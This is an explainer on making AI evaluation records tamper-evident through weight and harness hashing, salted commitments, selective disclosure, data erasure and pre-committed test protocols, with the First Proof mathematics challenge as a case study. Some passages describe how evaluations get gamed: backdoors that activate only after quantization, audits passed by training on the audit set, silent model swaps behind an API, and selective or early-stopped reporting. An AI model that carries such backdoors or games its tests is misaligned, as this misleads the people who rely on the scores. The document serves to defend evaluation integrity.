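# Cryptographic hashing, commitments and trusted timestamps for AI evaluation records

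## Hashing the weights, harness code and settings

AI developers test what their models can do, and a developer usually keeps the only full record of such a test. Readers of the score cannot tell whether somebody altered the record afterwards, unless the developer fixed it at the time in a way that outsiders can check.

An evaluation score applies to the specific model, code and settings used in the test. A developer that wants others to check the score later has to record these precisely enough that a reader can tell whether a file handed over for inspection is the one used in the test. The developer does this with a manifest, which lists every file and setting used in a campaign, each with its hash. A run is one attempt by a model at one test task, and a campaign is all the runs that answer one evaluation question about one model. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that changes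 if even one bit of the file changes. The developer then hashes the manifest too, so any later change to the list would change that final hash.

Software publishers already make such lists for models they release. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends signing one manifest for all of a model's files rather than signing each file separately. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A model usually comes as weights (the numbers it learned in training), configuration files and a tokenizer, which can become mismatched if they are signed separately. An evaluation manifest must also cover the harness, the code that gives the model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result.

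### Three ways to hash the weights

The simplest method is to run a standard function such as SHA-256 over each file in the checkpoint directory and record the file's path and hash. Anyone with ordinary software can repeat the calculation many years later, and a verifier who needs only some of the files can check those alone. The drawback is that the hash also depends on the file's header, padding, any stray metadata and the order of its tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights).

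Hashing the tensors instead of the files that hold them keeps file packaging from affecting the hash. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF that expired on 2 October 2026, takes the SHA-256 of all weight tensors joined end to end "in canonical order". For large models, it hashes each layer and combines the results in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value changes if anything below it changes. The draft never defines the canonical order. Joining tensors end to end also loses the boundaries between them, so two models with the same sequence of numbers divided into differently shaped tensors would get the same hash. It is safer to sort the tensors by name, hash each one's name, shape, number format and raw bytes in a stated byte order, and then hash the resulting list.

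The third method cuts the checkpoint into shards, which may be separate files or fixed-length slices of one file, hashes each shard and then hashes the list of shard hashes. Several processors can work at once, and when a check fails the verifier learns which shard differs. However, the shard size becomes part of the hash's definition, because hashing the same file in 1 GB and 2 GB slices gives different but equally valid results.

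More elaborate schemes can also produce different hashes for the same model, depending on how they divide the weights. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes models directly in GPU memory and offers three layouts, each of which gives a different value. One first copies all layers into a single block of memory, another builds a separate tree for each layer, and the third reads the layers in place. A manifest entry therefore needs the method, the shard size and the version of the hashing tool as well as the algorithm name, such as "SHA-256".

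For an evaluation record, hashes of files or shards are the better main entry because existing tools support them. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the reference software for signing models, hashes files and file shards but not tensors. A tensor hash and the small program that computes it are worth adding as a second entry, in case someone repackages the weights.

### What a 1 TB checkpoint costs to hash

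Measured speeds suggest that hashing is fast enough for large models, though developers sometimes treat it as too slow. In an early benchmark, Sigstore signed Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model, on a server with 48 virtual processors. This took 12.2 seconds without sharding and 2.1 seconds with 1 GB shards hashed in parallel. Signing an 8 KB model on the same server took 0.8 and 1.0 seconds respectively, a fair estimate of the fixed overhead. Subtracting that overhead gives speeds of about 1.2 GB per second in series and 13 GB per second in parallel. At those rates, 1 TB takes roughly 14 minutes in series and 80 seconds in parallel.

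The parallel figure is optimistic. The server had 200 GB of memory, enough to hold the whole 14 GB model, whereas a 1 TB checkpoint has to come off the disks. The time is approximately

size ÷ min(processors × speed per processor, storage speed)

so storage that delivers 2 GB per second needs over eight minutes for 1 TB however many processors wait for the data. The benchmark was also a single run. On a small machine with two virtual processors the same 14 GB took about two minutes with either method, which scales to nearly two and a half hours for 1 TB.

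Other measurements are slower, though not by enough to change the conclusion. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) report that SHA-256 takes several minutes to hash 100 GB on an ordinary processor. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At four bytes per parameter, hashing 1 TB at that slowest rate would take a little over an hour. Their GPU version ran up to 269 times faster than the processor with SHA-3, and between 1.1 and 30 times faster with SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions.

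GPU hashing matters to a company that wants to check weights every time it loads them. But an evaluation campaign needs one full hash at the start, ideally computed on the machine that will serve the model, and perhaps another at the end. A quarter of an hour of hashing is short compared with the campaign's computing time.

### When the hash changes and the model hardly does

If a developer tests a checkpoint and then serves a compressed copy of it, the two will have completely different hashes. A reader who has only the hashes cannot tell whether the developer released a compressed copy of the tested model or a different model.

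Converting a model from one file format to another changes the file hash but can leave every weight, and therefore the tensor hash, unchanged. Resharding spreads the same weights over a different number of files, which also changes the file hashes but not the tensor hash. If the new layout splits individual tensors, the verifier has to rejoin them before hashing. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the weights themselves, so every hash of them changes, even when the model answers nearly every question as before.

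A claim that a quantized model behaves nearly the same as the original needs evidence. Sharif's draft cites research in which attackers planted harmful behaviour that appeared only after quantization, with a success rate of 88.7 percent, in models that passed standard security checks. A manifest should treat a quantized model as a new model, and the developer should give readers a record that links it to the original.

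Sharif's format for that record is a good starting point. It holds the hash of the source weights, the hash of the quantized weights, the method, the version and hash of the conversion tool, and, for each layer, the largest error and the mean squared error between old and new values. The draft treats an unusually large error in one layer as a possible sign of tampering. Small errors don't rule out tampering, since an attack of the kind just described can hide inside ordinary rounding. If the tool is deterministic, an auditor who has the source weights can get stronger evidence by running it again and checking that the output hash matches. The developer should also run a sample of the tasks on both versions, because they may score differently even when one is shown to have been made from the other.

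The record of a plain format conversion can consist of a list of file hashes for each copy and one tensor hash that both copies share. Anyone with access to both copies can confirm the record.

### The OpenSSF format and its users

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains the closest thing to a common format for model manifests. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature file that is stored beside the model and doesn't change the model's own files. It contains a list of file paths and hashes, inside an envelope with a digital signature over the whole list. A bundle around the envelope adds the certificate or public key that a verifier needs. The verifier checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the result with the signed list.

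Signers can use their own keys, company certificates, or Sigstore, an open-source service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to a login identity and records each signing event in a public log. The public log could be a problem for a confidential test, because outsiders can see from it that somebody at the company signed something that day. The software also works with a private Sigstore installation, which avoids this disclosure but provides no outside log.

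Most known users publish downloadable models. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, every NVIDIA model in the company's NGC catalogue has carried an OMS signature since March 2025. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists IBM and Cohere as new adopters, though IBM's *Signature verification* page for its Granite models still describes the feature as experimental. Kaggle, Google's model hub, had a prototype according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview from July, the working group's lead, Mihai Maruseac, said that Kaggle's upload library produces signatures and its servers check them. He described automatic checks in frameworks such as PyTorch as a future step.

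The format also works for unreleased models. The library treats a model as a directory of files, so a laboratory can already use it to sign an internal checkpoint or the harness directory. When the laboratory signs matters more than which tool it uses. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and advises signing as early as possible. For an evaluation, that means hashing the copy that the test machine loads. The hash identifies only a file on disk, so showing that the file produced the logged answers requires separate proof.

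The signature format does not yet have a settled place for evaluation results. When the first stable version came out in 2025, Google listed them among the metadata it hoped to protect. Maruseac said in July 2026 that version 2 should hold statements about test scores and about which models are quantized forms of others, but the group was still arguing over the file layout. One proposal puts each signed statement on its own line, and Maruseac conceded that somebody could delete a line. This is a serious defect for an evaluation record, because the missing line might contain a bad score. A signed score is also still only a claim attributed to its signer. According to the Coalition's paper, if the claim proves false, the reader's remedy is to trust the signer less.

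### What else changes a score

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of government evaluators, asks for the model version, temperature, and system and user prompts. If a second model does the grading, it also asks for that model's version and prompt. A manifest needs a longer list when the tested model uses tools and runs code.

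| Item | What the manifest should hold | How it can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters (small add-on weight files) | Hash of each adapter and of the base weights it modifies | An adapter can add a skill or remove refusals |
| System prompt | Exact text, and the template that wraps each message | Wording alters how the model approaches a task |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other sampling limits, random seed, attempts per task | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
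| Token and time budgets | Limits per reply and per run, and the rule for runs that hit them | A short budget cuts off slow solutions |
| Tools | Tool code and the descriptions the model reads | A missing tool can make a task impossible |
| Container image | Hash of the image | Installed programs differ between builds |
| Dependency versions | Full list with a hash per package, including the inference software | Numerical changes alter sampled text |
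| Network policy | Firewall rules and permitted addresses | Web access can expose answers |
| Task set | Hash of each task and answer key, and the rule that selected them | Dropping hard tasks raises the average |
| Grader | Model, prompt and settings, scoring code, any instructions to human graders | A lenient grader passes more runs |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, with their versions and thresholds | Refusals can look like inability |

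Several of these items have names, but a name can't replace a hash because it can stay the same when the contents change. A container tag such as "latest" points to whatever image its owner last uploaded under that tag, and a dataset keeps its name when someone corrects the answer key. For adapters, Spoczynski and Melara point out that the record also has to bind the adapter to its base model, since a valid hash for each does not show that the developer used them together. The manifest should list the combination as its own entry, including the order in which the developer applied the adapters and the strength of each.

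Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source harness, already logs much of this information. As of 2025, its log format has fields for the task and its arguments, the model name, the generation settings, the limits on messages, tokens and time, the dataset name and the sample identifiers. The log also includes the Git commit of the code, the version of Inspect and the full transcript of each run. This is a good record of the settings, but the log has no standard field for a hash of the weights, and a Git commit leaves out any edits the developer had not yet committed. A developer can compute the missing hashes before the first run and add them to the log's free-form metadata field.

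Settings also need a canonical form before hashing. The temperatures "1" and "1.0" are the same setting, but they hash differently because their bytes differ. Writing the same options in another order also changes the hash. Sorting the keys and using one number format solves both problems. Most settings are also short and easy to guess, so a developer cannot rely on a bare hash to keep them secret.

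### The evaluator who has only an API

An outside evaluator that reaches the model through the developer's API can hash its own part of the manifest (tasks, harness, tools, prompts and grading code), but it has no access to the weights. Many published evaluations give the model's name instead of a hash of the weights. The provider can point that name at new weights, or keep the weights and change the hidden system prompt, the safety filter or the numerical precision. Sharif's draft lists among its threats a provider that silently swaps in a weaker model to save money. By putting a date in the name, the provider makes a more specific promise, but the evaluator still has to trust the provider to keep it.

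The evaluator can keep every identifier that might later help match its calls with the provider's internal records: the model name it requested and the one returned, the endpoint address, the time of each call, the request number, and the backend fingerprint if the provider returns one. It should also keep the full requests and responses as raw bytes, along with the client software version, because client libraries sometimes add default settings that the evaluator didn't set.

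Such identifiers help only if the provider keeps the records they are matched against. Before the campaign starts, the evaluator should therefore ask for a signed statement that a given endpoint will serve weights with a given hash, under a given safeguard configuration, between two stated times. The statement reveals nothing about the weights except their hash. If the provider later shows a regulator a checkpoint with a different hash, it will contradict the signed statement. Sharif goes further and proposes that every response carry the weight hash and a signature over the request and the answer, though he notes that no production system did this as of March 2026. Even that signature would prove only what the provider claimed about an answer, not which weights computed it.

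A developer with full access to its own model can still have the same weakness in its grader. If the harness sends transcripts to another company's API for scoring, the developer cannot hash the grader's weights for the manifest. An unannounced update to the grader halfway through the campaign can then shift the scores while every other entry in the manifest still matches. A grader with downloadable weights avoids this problem.

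### False alarms from format changes

A hash mismatch does not show its cause, and harmless mismatches are common. IBM tells users to fetch the full tensor files before verifying a Granite model, and to check that no files in the folder have been added, removed or changed. Its command also skips two items that the version-control software leaves there. Sigstore's *Releases* page notes that the signing tool has since gained an option to ignore files not listed in the manifest. This prevents false alarms from extra files, but it is a risky default for an evaluation because an extra file in a harness directory may be code that runs.

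New versions of the format also cause problems. The signing library's developers tried several test formats before its first stable release, and some early users began signing with one of them. Maruseac recalled in the OpenSSF interview that the release, which settled on a single format, caused compatibility problems for those users even though their models had not changed.

Re-saving is more likely to change the hash of an evaluation log than of a weights file, because harness developers often add fields to their logs. If an archivist opens a 2026 log in 2029 software and saves it again, the software may fill in default values, reorder fields or compress the file differently. Any of these changes the hash, even though the log still contains every run. Inspect can write the same log in a compressed format or as plain JSON, and converting between them also changes the hash.

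The main protection is to hash the bytes as the harness first wrote them and never overwrite them. Anyone who needs a newer format should make a copy, with a linking record like the one for converted weights. The hashed content should include the format's version number, so that a verifier knows which rules to apply and nobody can change the number later without detection. OMS does this with a type label ending in "v1.0" in the signed statement, and Maruseac has said that version 2 must still read the current signatures.

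On the project's issue tracker, the developer ralphbean asked how other signed statements about a model should relate to the model's own signature. If the model's signature included the hashes of those statements, adding to one of the files later would make the model fail its check even though the model had not changed. Statements that will be added over time, such as new test results, should therefore stay outside the signature and refer to the model by its hash.

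The developer should archive the verification program next to the manifest, with a small sample file and its correct hash. A reader in 2031 who gets a mismatch can then run the program on the sample. If the sample also fails, the fault is probably in the software. If it passes, the developer needs to explain the mismatch and can't easily blame the file format.

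## Committing to records without revealing them

Publishing the hash of a record fixes its contents, but doesn't always keep them secret. Suppose a developer does 12,000 evaluation runs and publishes the SHA-256 hash of the number of successes, while keeping the number itself confidential. The number must be between 0 and 12,000, so anyone can hash all 12,001 possible values and see which one matches. This takes a laptop a fraction of a second. A pass or fail mark is even easier to recover, because it has only two possible values.

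Adding predictable details to the hashed text does little to hide the result. If the developer hashes "run 4817, task 212, fail", a reader who knows the format and the list of 300 tasks can find the result for that run by hashing at most 600 candidates, a pass and a fail for each task. Nobody can guess a long transcript word for word, but anyone who obtains a leaked copy can use the published hash to confirm that it is genuine.

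Some proposals for AI audit records still use bare hashes. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, describes records for settings such as clinical trials. Each field in a record is the plain hash of some part of an event. Kao proves that one record cannot serve as evidence for two different events and that nobody can forge a record without the signing key. The paper does not prove that the fields hide their contents, and a plain hash of a pass mark would not hide the mark. The system's designer chooses how to encode each field, however, and could include a secret random value in the encoding. Kao's company has applied for patents on parts of the implementation.

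### The salted commitment

A cryptographic commitment ties its owner to a record without revealing the record. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) defines a commitment as the output of a function that takes a message and a random value. It must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning its owner cannot feasibly open it to two different messages. The paper uses commitments to tie a company to one private model during an audit.

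The simplest construction is

commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ content)

where the salt is 32 fresh random bytes (256 bits) and ‖ means joining end to end. The developer publishes the commitment and keeps the salt and the content. To open the commitment, it hands over both, and the reader repeats the calculation.

An outsider who wants to test whether the content is "812" now also has to find the salt, and there are about 10^77 possible salts. Trying them all at 10^21 attempts per second would take around 10^56 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. This holds only if the salt comes from a cryptographic random generator, since a salt based on the time of the run would be easy to guess.

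The reader must also check the salt's length. Otherwise, a developer that committed to "812" successes could move the "8" to the end of the salt and open the same commitment as "12" successes.

A plain salted hash relies on two assumptions about the hash function. Binding requires that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Otherwise, a developer could prepare a good and a bad score with the same commitment and decide later which to open. Hiding requires that the hash reveal no part of its input, because a function could prevent anyone from recovering the whole input and still leak the few bits that hold the score. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 hides its input this well, though cryptographers know of no practical attack. Developers can also use the salt as the key in HMAC, a standard way to combine a secret key with a hash function. With either method, binding applies to each commitment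 separately, so a developer could still publish several and open only the most flattering.

### Opening one score

If the developer makes a single commitment to the whole campaign, it has to hand over every transcript to prove one score. It can avoid this by giving each field of each run its own salt. The table shows this for run 4,817, where H is SHA-256 applied to a list in a fixed format.

| Field | Content | Field commitment |
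|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights | c1 = H(salt 1, "model", content) |
| Task | Full text of task 212 | c2 = H(salt 2, "task", content) |
| Transcript | Everything the harness recorded | c3 = H(salt 3, "transcript", content) |
| Score | "pass" | c4 = H(salt 4, "score", content) |

The developer then computes a commitment for the whole run, r = H("run 4817", c1, c2, c3, c4), and publishes r. Including the field names prevents the developer from later presenting the "pass" from a minor check as the score.

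To open only the score, the developer gives the reader the run number, the word "pass", salt 4, and the commitments c1, c2 and c3. The reader computes c4 from the first three items, combines it with c1, c2 and c3, and checks that the result equals r. The model, task and transcript stay hidden. A short inclusion proof can then show that r belongs to the campaign's log.

A pass mark means little if the reader doesn't know which model it belongs to, so the developer will usually open the model field as well. It could also open the score of every run, which would let anyone count the successes without seeing a transcript. Each opening takes 128 bytes for the salt and the three other commitments, or about 1.5 MB for 12,000 runs. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data, could show the total without opening individual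 scores, but it requires much more computation.

Each message in the transcript can also have its own commitment. The developer could then show how the model approached a biology task while withholding the messages that contain a dangerous procedure.

### What identity documents already do

Digital identity systems use nearly the same construction. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines an internet standard called SD-JWT. An issuer, such as a government office, signs a document in which hashes replace the holder's personal details. The holder receives each detail in a separate package with its label and its own salt, and passes on only the packages a verifier needs. In the standard's main example, a man shows his name, address and one of his two nationalities, and withholds his email address, telephone number and date of birth. *Selective Disclosure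 CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2026), still a draft, adapts the standard to a compact binary format.

SD-JWT needs no canonical form, because its hash covers the exact encoded text of each package and the verifier hashes that text as received. The standard recommends salts of at least 128 bits, which is already enough to prevent guessing. A 256-bit salt adds 16 bytes and gives a safety margin for records that must stay secret for decades.

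Evaluations and identity checks differ in who has a reason to cheat. SD-JWT assumes that the issuer and the holder are separate, so Fett and colleagues describe resistance to collisions (two inputs with the same hash) as desirable but not essential for its expected uses. It becomes essential when a developer tests its own model, because the developer is then both issuer and holder. If an outside evaluator signs the records, the two roles are separate again.

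Standard SD-JWT software would also hide gaps in a transcript. When the holder withholds an item from a list, the verifier's program leaves it out and closes up the list, so a reader could see message 5 directly after message 2 with no sign that anything was missing. Anyone who passes the record on can also remove further packages without breaking the issuer's signature. Software for evaluation records should mark every withheld message, and the developer should sign the exact set of fields that it opens, which SD-JWT supports through an optional holder signature.

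### What outsiders can still learn

Salts hide the contents of a record but not the number of records. Competitors can estimate the size of a campaign from a published log of 12,000 run commitments. If each message has its own commitment, a reader who receives any opening from a run can see how many messages the run contained. Kao warns that the length of an audit record can reveal what kind of event it describes, and proposes entries of fixed size. Hashes have a fixed size, but encrypted transcripts do not, so the developer should pad the transcripts if outsiders can see their file sizes.

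When the number of entries is sensitive, Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that correspond to no entry. In an evaluation log, the developer could claim that an unopened commitment to a real run was a decoy, and nobody could show otherwise. A salted commitment to the word "empty" is safer padding because the developer can open it when a reader asks for a full count.

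The times at which commitments appear also reveal when a campaign took place, and the gaps between them suggest how long the runs lasted. Publishing one batch a day hides most of this, but gives the developer up to a day to alter a record before anyone outside holds its hash. If the harness runs the tasks of a public benchmark in their listed order, the run number identifies the task. Running the tasks in random order prevents this.

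Reusing salts makes the guessing attack possible again. If the whole campaign shares one salt, opening any field gives readers the salt for all the others. Suppose instead that all the scores share one salt and all the model fields share another. When the developer opens the model field of every run, readers also receive 12,000 score commitments, which have only two distinct values. They can count the runs with each value, and once one score is opened, they know which value means a pass.

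Two readers can also compare what they received and tell that it came from the same run, because both hold the same r. This linking is useful for evaluation records, since two regulators can confirm that the developer showed them the same run, but Fett and colleagues treat it as a privacy weakness of all salted-hash schemes.

### Who keeps the salts

With four fields per run, the example campaign has 48,000 salts, which take up about 1.5 MB. The developer can store them all or derive them from a single master key by applying HMAC to each run number and field name. A master key is easier to back up, but anyone who steals it can attack every short field in the campaign, and the developer cannot destroy one salt while keeping the key. Any field the developer may later have to erase therefore needs an independent random salt.

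Fett and colleagues advise issuers and verifiers not to keep opened fields after use. They allow exceptions, such as for legal audits, if the storage is secure and someone has assessed the effect on privacy. Evaluation records need such an exception because someone must be able to open them years later.

If the developer holds the only copy of the salts, it can claim to have lost those for embarrassing runs. An auditor, law firm or regulator should therefore hold a second copy. Anyone with the salts and the field commitments can find every pass/fail result by trying both values, so the salts need the same protection as the scores. The developer can encrypt the second copy and split the decryption key among three holders, so that any two of them together can recover the key.

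| What happens | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| The salt is gone but the record survives | Nobody can link that field to its commitment, but other fields still open |
| The record is gone but the salt survives | The developer can recover short fields by guessing, and readers can check any surviving copy of the transcript |
| Both are gone | The commitment shows only that an entry existed, and other entries still verify |
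| The salt leaks | Outsiders can guess short fields, but the developer still cannot change them |

Readers should not leave out runs that the developer cannot open. If the developer opens 812 runs as successes and cannot open the scores of another 40, the true number of successes is between 812 and 852. In a test for a dangerous ability, the prudent figure is 852.

### Deleting personal data

Run records can contain the names of human testers, conversations with real users, or web pages about real people that the model read during a task. European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, so the developer needs a way to erase the data without breaking the log that contains its hash.

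The closest official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that coordinates national regulators. The guidelines apply to an ordinary evaluation log only by analogy, and even blockchains that a single organisation runs for itself fall partly outside their scope. But evaluation logs and blockchains have the same difficulty with deletion.

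According to the EDPB, a salted hash of personal data is itself personal data, even when the original and the salt are stored elsewhere. Once the controller deletes the salt, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original, as long as the hash function remains unbroken and the salt was random and never leaked. The EDPB accepts that an organisation can meet an erasure request by making the remaining data effectively anonymous, but warns that this is difficult in practice. A leftover hash can therefore stop being personal data, but the developer has to show that nobody can reasonably link it to a person.

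Erasing personal data normally means deleting both the data and the salt. A surviving transcript with a tester's name is still personal data. If only the salt survives, someone could hash every employee's name with it and find the tester. The deletion must also cover the outside holder's copy and any copies that readers received when the developer opened the record.

The EDPB is more confident about perfectly hiding commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. It says that such a commitment is useless once the original data and its random value are gone. A salted SHA-256 hash is not perfectly hiding. Pedersen commitments, the best-known scheme that is, are binding only if a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and a large quantum computer could solve it. A developer with such a computer could open an old commitment to any score, so the hash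 is the better choice for a record that must stay binding for decades.

The same hash could be personal data for the developer but not for an outside party that stores only the hashes. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that whether pseudonymised data counts as personal data depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The case arose from the resolution of a Spanish bank, so applying its reasoning to evaluation logs is an inference.

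The guidelines also leave some doubt about whether to put hashed personal data in a shared log. One passage recommends a commitment or keyed hash where personal data must go on a blockchain, while another advises against recording hashed personal data there at all. It is safer to keep personal data out of the records from the start by giving testers code numbers and using fictional people in the tasks.

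Where that isn't possible, separate fields limit the damage from a deletion. The developer can erase the transcript of run 4,817 and its salt but keep c3, so r still verifies and the score can still be opened. Nobody can then check the score against the transcript, so an auditor should regrade the run before the deletion and sign the result. The developer should also log the date and legal reason for the deletion, so that later readers can distinguish it from an attempt to hide evidence.

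## Fixing the plan, the model and the test questions before the run

The meaning of a test result depends partly on what each party knew when it made its commitments. If a developer sees the questions before it commits to its weights, it may have trained the model on them, and even a perfect score is then weak evidence of how the model handles new questions. If the evaluator picks the pass mark after seeing the scores, it can make almost any model pass or fail.

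### When the developer sees the questions first

Luck and colleagues demonstrated the problem in audits that use zero-knowledge proofs. In these audits, a company commits to a private model and proves, without revealing the model, that it does well enough on an audit dataset. The cryptography works as intended, but the company has already seen the audit data when it commits.

To carry out the attack, the company puts every audit example in the training data with its correct label, and surrounds each one with near-identical examples that carry a wrong label. It then trains a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by yes/no tests, in the ordinary way. The tree gives the right answer in a tiny region around each audit example and the wrong answer nearly everywhere else. One such model scored over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on fresh examples from the same source.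 The experiments covered six public datasets, mostly with 1,000 audit examples each. A variant of the attack made a model look almost perfectly fair even though it treated men and women very differently.

Standard statistical tests did not reliably expose the forged training data, because the company can add copies of the audit examples until the two datasets look alike. The attack also worked when the company knew only part of the audit set. The formal proof covers decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But a language model developer can do something simpler and train directly on leaked questions and answers.

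Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three let the company choose or shape the data on which the guarantee depends. The other three leave open when the company sees the audit data, and their designers suggest public datasets, which any company could study in advance.

The proposed repair is to change the order. The company commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test examples, and only then does the company prove its result. The paper also works out how many examples the auditor needs. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t, and the auditor passes any model whose observed error rate is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. With n independently drawn examples, the probability of failing a model that meets the limit, or of passing one whose true error rate is above t + 2δ, is at most

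2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, the risk of a mistake is below 0.001. Barring such a mistake, a model that passes a 10 percent limit has a true error rate of at most 14 percent.

Evaluations of frontier models usually have far fewer tasks. With 300 tasks and the same risk, the margin grows to about 11 points, and the guarantee for the same model weakens to 32.5 percent. An exact calculation would give a somewhat better figure. Running each task 40 times, for 12,000 runs, doesn't improve the formula's guarantee, because n counts independently drawn tasks, not repeated attempts at the same ones.

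### A protocol in five steps

An evaluation of a frontier model can use the same order without any zero-knowledge proofs.

1. The developer commits to the manifest, including the weights, system prompt and safeguards.
2. The evaluator commits to a pool of questions, their answer keys and the grading rules. Each question gets its own salt.
3. Both sign the plan and publish a commitment to it. The plan states the number of runs, the token and time budgets, the stopping rule, the threshold, the treatment of crashed runs and the method for drawing tasks.
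4. The parties draw the tasks, using randomness that neither of them controls.
5. The evaluator opens the chosen questions to the harness, which checks them against the commitments before the first run.

The first two steps can happen in either order, because neither commitment reveals its contents. One of the schemes that withstood the attack starts in much the same way. According to Luck and colleagues, the company commits to its model and the client commits to its test set. Both also put money into escrow, and the company loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy once the client reveals the questions.

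The plan needs to include the stopping rule because stopping early can change the result even when every recorded run is genuine. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task half the time. If the plan fixes the number of runs at nine, failures will outnumber successes in half of tests. If the developer can instead stop as soon as failures outnumber successes, with a maximum of nine runs, it will get that result in about 75 percent of tests.

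The protocol assumes that the evaluator kept the questions secret before the developer committed. If somebody leaked them earlier, the commitments will still verify, but the score will be misleading. A developer that writes its own questions has the same problem, since it cannot show that the people who trained the model never saw them. An outsider should therefore write at least some of the questions.

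### Drawing the tasks

Luck and colleagues propose a repair in which the auditor draws the sample alone, and they assume that the auditor follows the rules. Readers of a public evaluation may not want to assume that, because an evaluator that has tried an earlier version of the model knows roughly which tasks the model fails and could fill the sample mostly with those or mostly with the others.

The two parties can draw the tasks together instead. The developer and the evaluator each pick a random 32-byte number and publish a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, the parties open them and combine the two numbers bit by bit (an operation called XOR) to get the seed for the draw. If either party chose its number at random and kept it secret, the other could not have steered the result.

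The draw needs protection against two tricks. First, one party could copy the other's commitment and later its opening. The two numbers would then be identical, so XOR would give a seed of all zeros, which the copier could predict. Including each party's name in the committed text prevents this, because a copied commitment would open with the wrong name. Second, a party could wait to open second, learn the seed first, and refuse to continue if the chosen tasks look unfavourable.

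A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes an unpredictable number at fixed times, removes the advantage of opening second. The plan names a future beacon time, and both parties must open their numbers before then. The seed is the hash of their two numbers and the beacon's, so neither party knows it when deciding whether to open. The beacon also helps readers who suspect that the developer and the evaluator are colluding, because without it the two could choose the seed by agreeing on their numbers in advance.

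To choose 300 tasks from a pool of 3,000, the parties hash the seed together with each task's number and take the tasks with the 300 lowest hashes. Anyone can repeat this calculation later. The other 2,700 tasks stay secret and can be used to test another model, which saves work because tasks that a developer has seen are no longer safe for testing its next model.

### First Proof

A public mathematics challenge in February 2026 used only some of these steps. On 5 February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten previously unpublished research problems that they had already solved, and posted the encrypted answers. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026) reported that the answers would become readable just before midnight on 13 February.

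The encryption kept the answers secret and gave the organisers a way to show later that they had fixed them in advance. But encryption alone is not always binding, because with some common ciphers a person can prepare one encrypted file that opens to two different texts under two different keys. Publishing a salted hash of the answers with the encrypted file would rule this out.

A commitment also cannot show that an answer is new. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, a proof nearly identical to the ninth answer already existed, and a web archive held a sketch of the first. While choosing the questions, the organisers had also tried many of them on Google and OpenAI systems. They turned off data sharing, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that Google still kept such chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. An evaluator that can reach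 a model only through its developer's API should treat any trial run as disclosing the question to the developer.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives its release time as 12:00 a.m. Pacific time on 14 February, about a minute after the answers were due. Nobody could have studied ten proofs and rewritten ten attempts in a minute, but readers have to rely on the company's account of when it finished. That account mentions no hash published beforehand, though the company could have posted one on social media, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the results.

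If OpenAI published the hash of its file before the deadline, anyone with the original file could confirm that the attempts existed before the answers came out and that nobody edited them later. They would need the original because the company has since released a version with an added appendix, which would have a different hash.

A hash of the file could not show which model wrote the proofs or how much people helped. OpenAI said that the model was still in training that week and that staff sometimes suggested it retry promising strategies. The model solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued, so the total combines results from several versions. To tie each proof to one version, OpenAI would have needed to commit to each checkpoint before using it.

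The organisers had not set a formal grading scheme, and said their list should not yet count as a benchmark. Without agreed graders and a marking rule, OpenAI had to judge its own answers. Scientific American reported that Pachocki and his colleagues at first thought six of their solutions were probably correct. Six days after the release, OpenAI put the number at five or more because it had concluded that its answer to the second problem was wrong.

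*A First Proof Sprint* (2026) uses saved prompts and Git commit messages to reconstruct about 48 hours of work by another participant and several AI systems. It is a useful account of how they worked, but Git takes its dates from the user's computer, and the user can change them. A separate mathematics challenge run by the Ramanujan Machine records times more reliably, because its website publicly lists submitters' SHA-256 hashes with the time of each submission, starting on 1 July 2026.

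### What the later batches changed

For the second batch, the organisers ran all four AI systems themselves between 28 May and 1 June, rather than relying on participants' accounts as before (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system could call only publicly available models and had to attempt the ten problems in one go, within 24 hours and without human help. The organisers started a fresh cloud machine for each system and required the entrants to let them publish the code, outputs and logs.

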